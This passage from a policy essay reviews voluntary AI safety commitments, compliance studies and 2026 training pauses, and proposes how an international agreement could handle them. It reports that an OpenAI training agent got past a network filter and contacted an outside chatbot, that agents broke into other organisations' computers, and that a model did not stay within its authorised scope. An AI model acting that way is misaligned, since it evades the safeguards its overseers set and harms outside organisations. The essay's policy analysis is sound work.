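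The accord's wording is weaker than its list of measures suggests. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States points out that the companies write that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls and audits. He says a government lawyer would strike both words from any agreement meant to bind a company. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards and best practices. The law requires the committee's agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, and capable of being monitored and enforced. The accord would fail that test, although he finds promising ideas in it.

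Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks argued that security laws would punish companies that neglected the problem, The News International reports. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. That change would make the accord much more usable as a support phase, because an official would know which companies had fallen short when the government had to decide what to do next. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the signing showed that the government was listening to people's concerns but still believed that regulation holds back innovation.

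Other regulators had already begun to place requirements on the developers' customers and potential victims. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. Unlike the accord, this set a deadline for institutions whose supervisor has real powers, though it did not restrain developers.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

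The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that made those commitments. They used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

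These scores measure visible compliance. A company might guard its model weights well and sensibly refuse to describe how, so the security score probably understates what companies do. This secrecy is still a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the promise, because an outsider cannot tell good secret security from none. Confidential inspection would address this better than requiring companies to publish more.

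At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing the gravest risks and to say when they would stop developing a model. Twelve companies later published one. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent, so each company could have raised its score substantially by adopting practices that others had already published. One of the most common omissions was a capability threshold at which the company would pause development. The study did not assess whether companies behaved better or worse than their documents suggested.

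Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

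The reasoning has some merit, because if one developer stops while the others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous model a little later from a less careful company. But the pledge then holds only when keeping it requires little sacrifice. Under the new policy, Anthropic need not pause in a close race, which is when other people would most want a developer to pause. Because the pledge was voluntary, no regulator could hold the company to the old version or require its rivals to match it.

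### The pauses of summer 2026

Six months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this form of training, a model tries actions and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

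OpenAI soon paused again, after an agent in one of its training runs got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. Within five days the company said it would stop all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models could operate tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

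These decisions suggest that developers will sometimes give something up without a penalty. They were also much faster than anything the Commission has done, because the engineers who discovered the problem could switch off the machines. A pause imposed under a treaty would also depend on these engineers.

But they are poor evidence for relying on goodwill. The companies acted after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The EU had just gained its powers and, as Virkkunen noted, several American states were investigating. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also refers to a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can tell how much of the companies' caution came from fear of the models rather than the courts. The companies also did not have to satisfy any outside body before they resumed. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August, and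 the agent escaped its network limits 23 days later, although no public evidence connects the two.

A support phase with no sanctions behind it will therefore probably produce some safety work, mostly where the work requires few resources, is visible, or is in the company's own interest after a scare. It is least likely to make a developer accept a limit that would cause it to fall behind its competitors. The EU's year of leniency was different because everyone knew that fines would follow. How much that knowledge mattered is unknown, since no similar group of developers had the same code without the fines. The companies with missing training summaries show that a distant penalty does not make every developer comply.

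Because developers can stop quickly, an international agreement could leave them free to pause on their own but require them to report the pause to the inspectorate the same day and say what they were trying to fix. If the pause followed a serious incident, the developer could restart only after outside testers had checked the repair. The testers would need a deadline of perhaps two weeks, because a company that expected its pause to last for months might not begin one.
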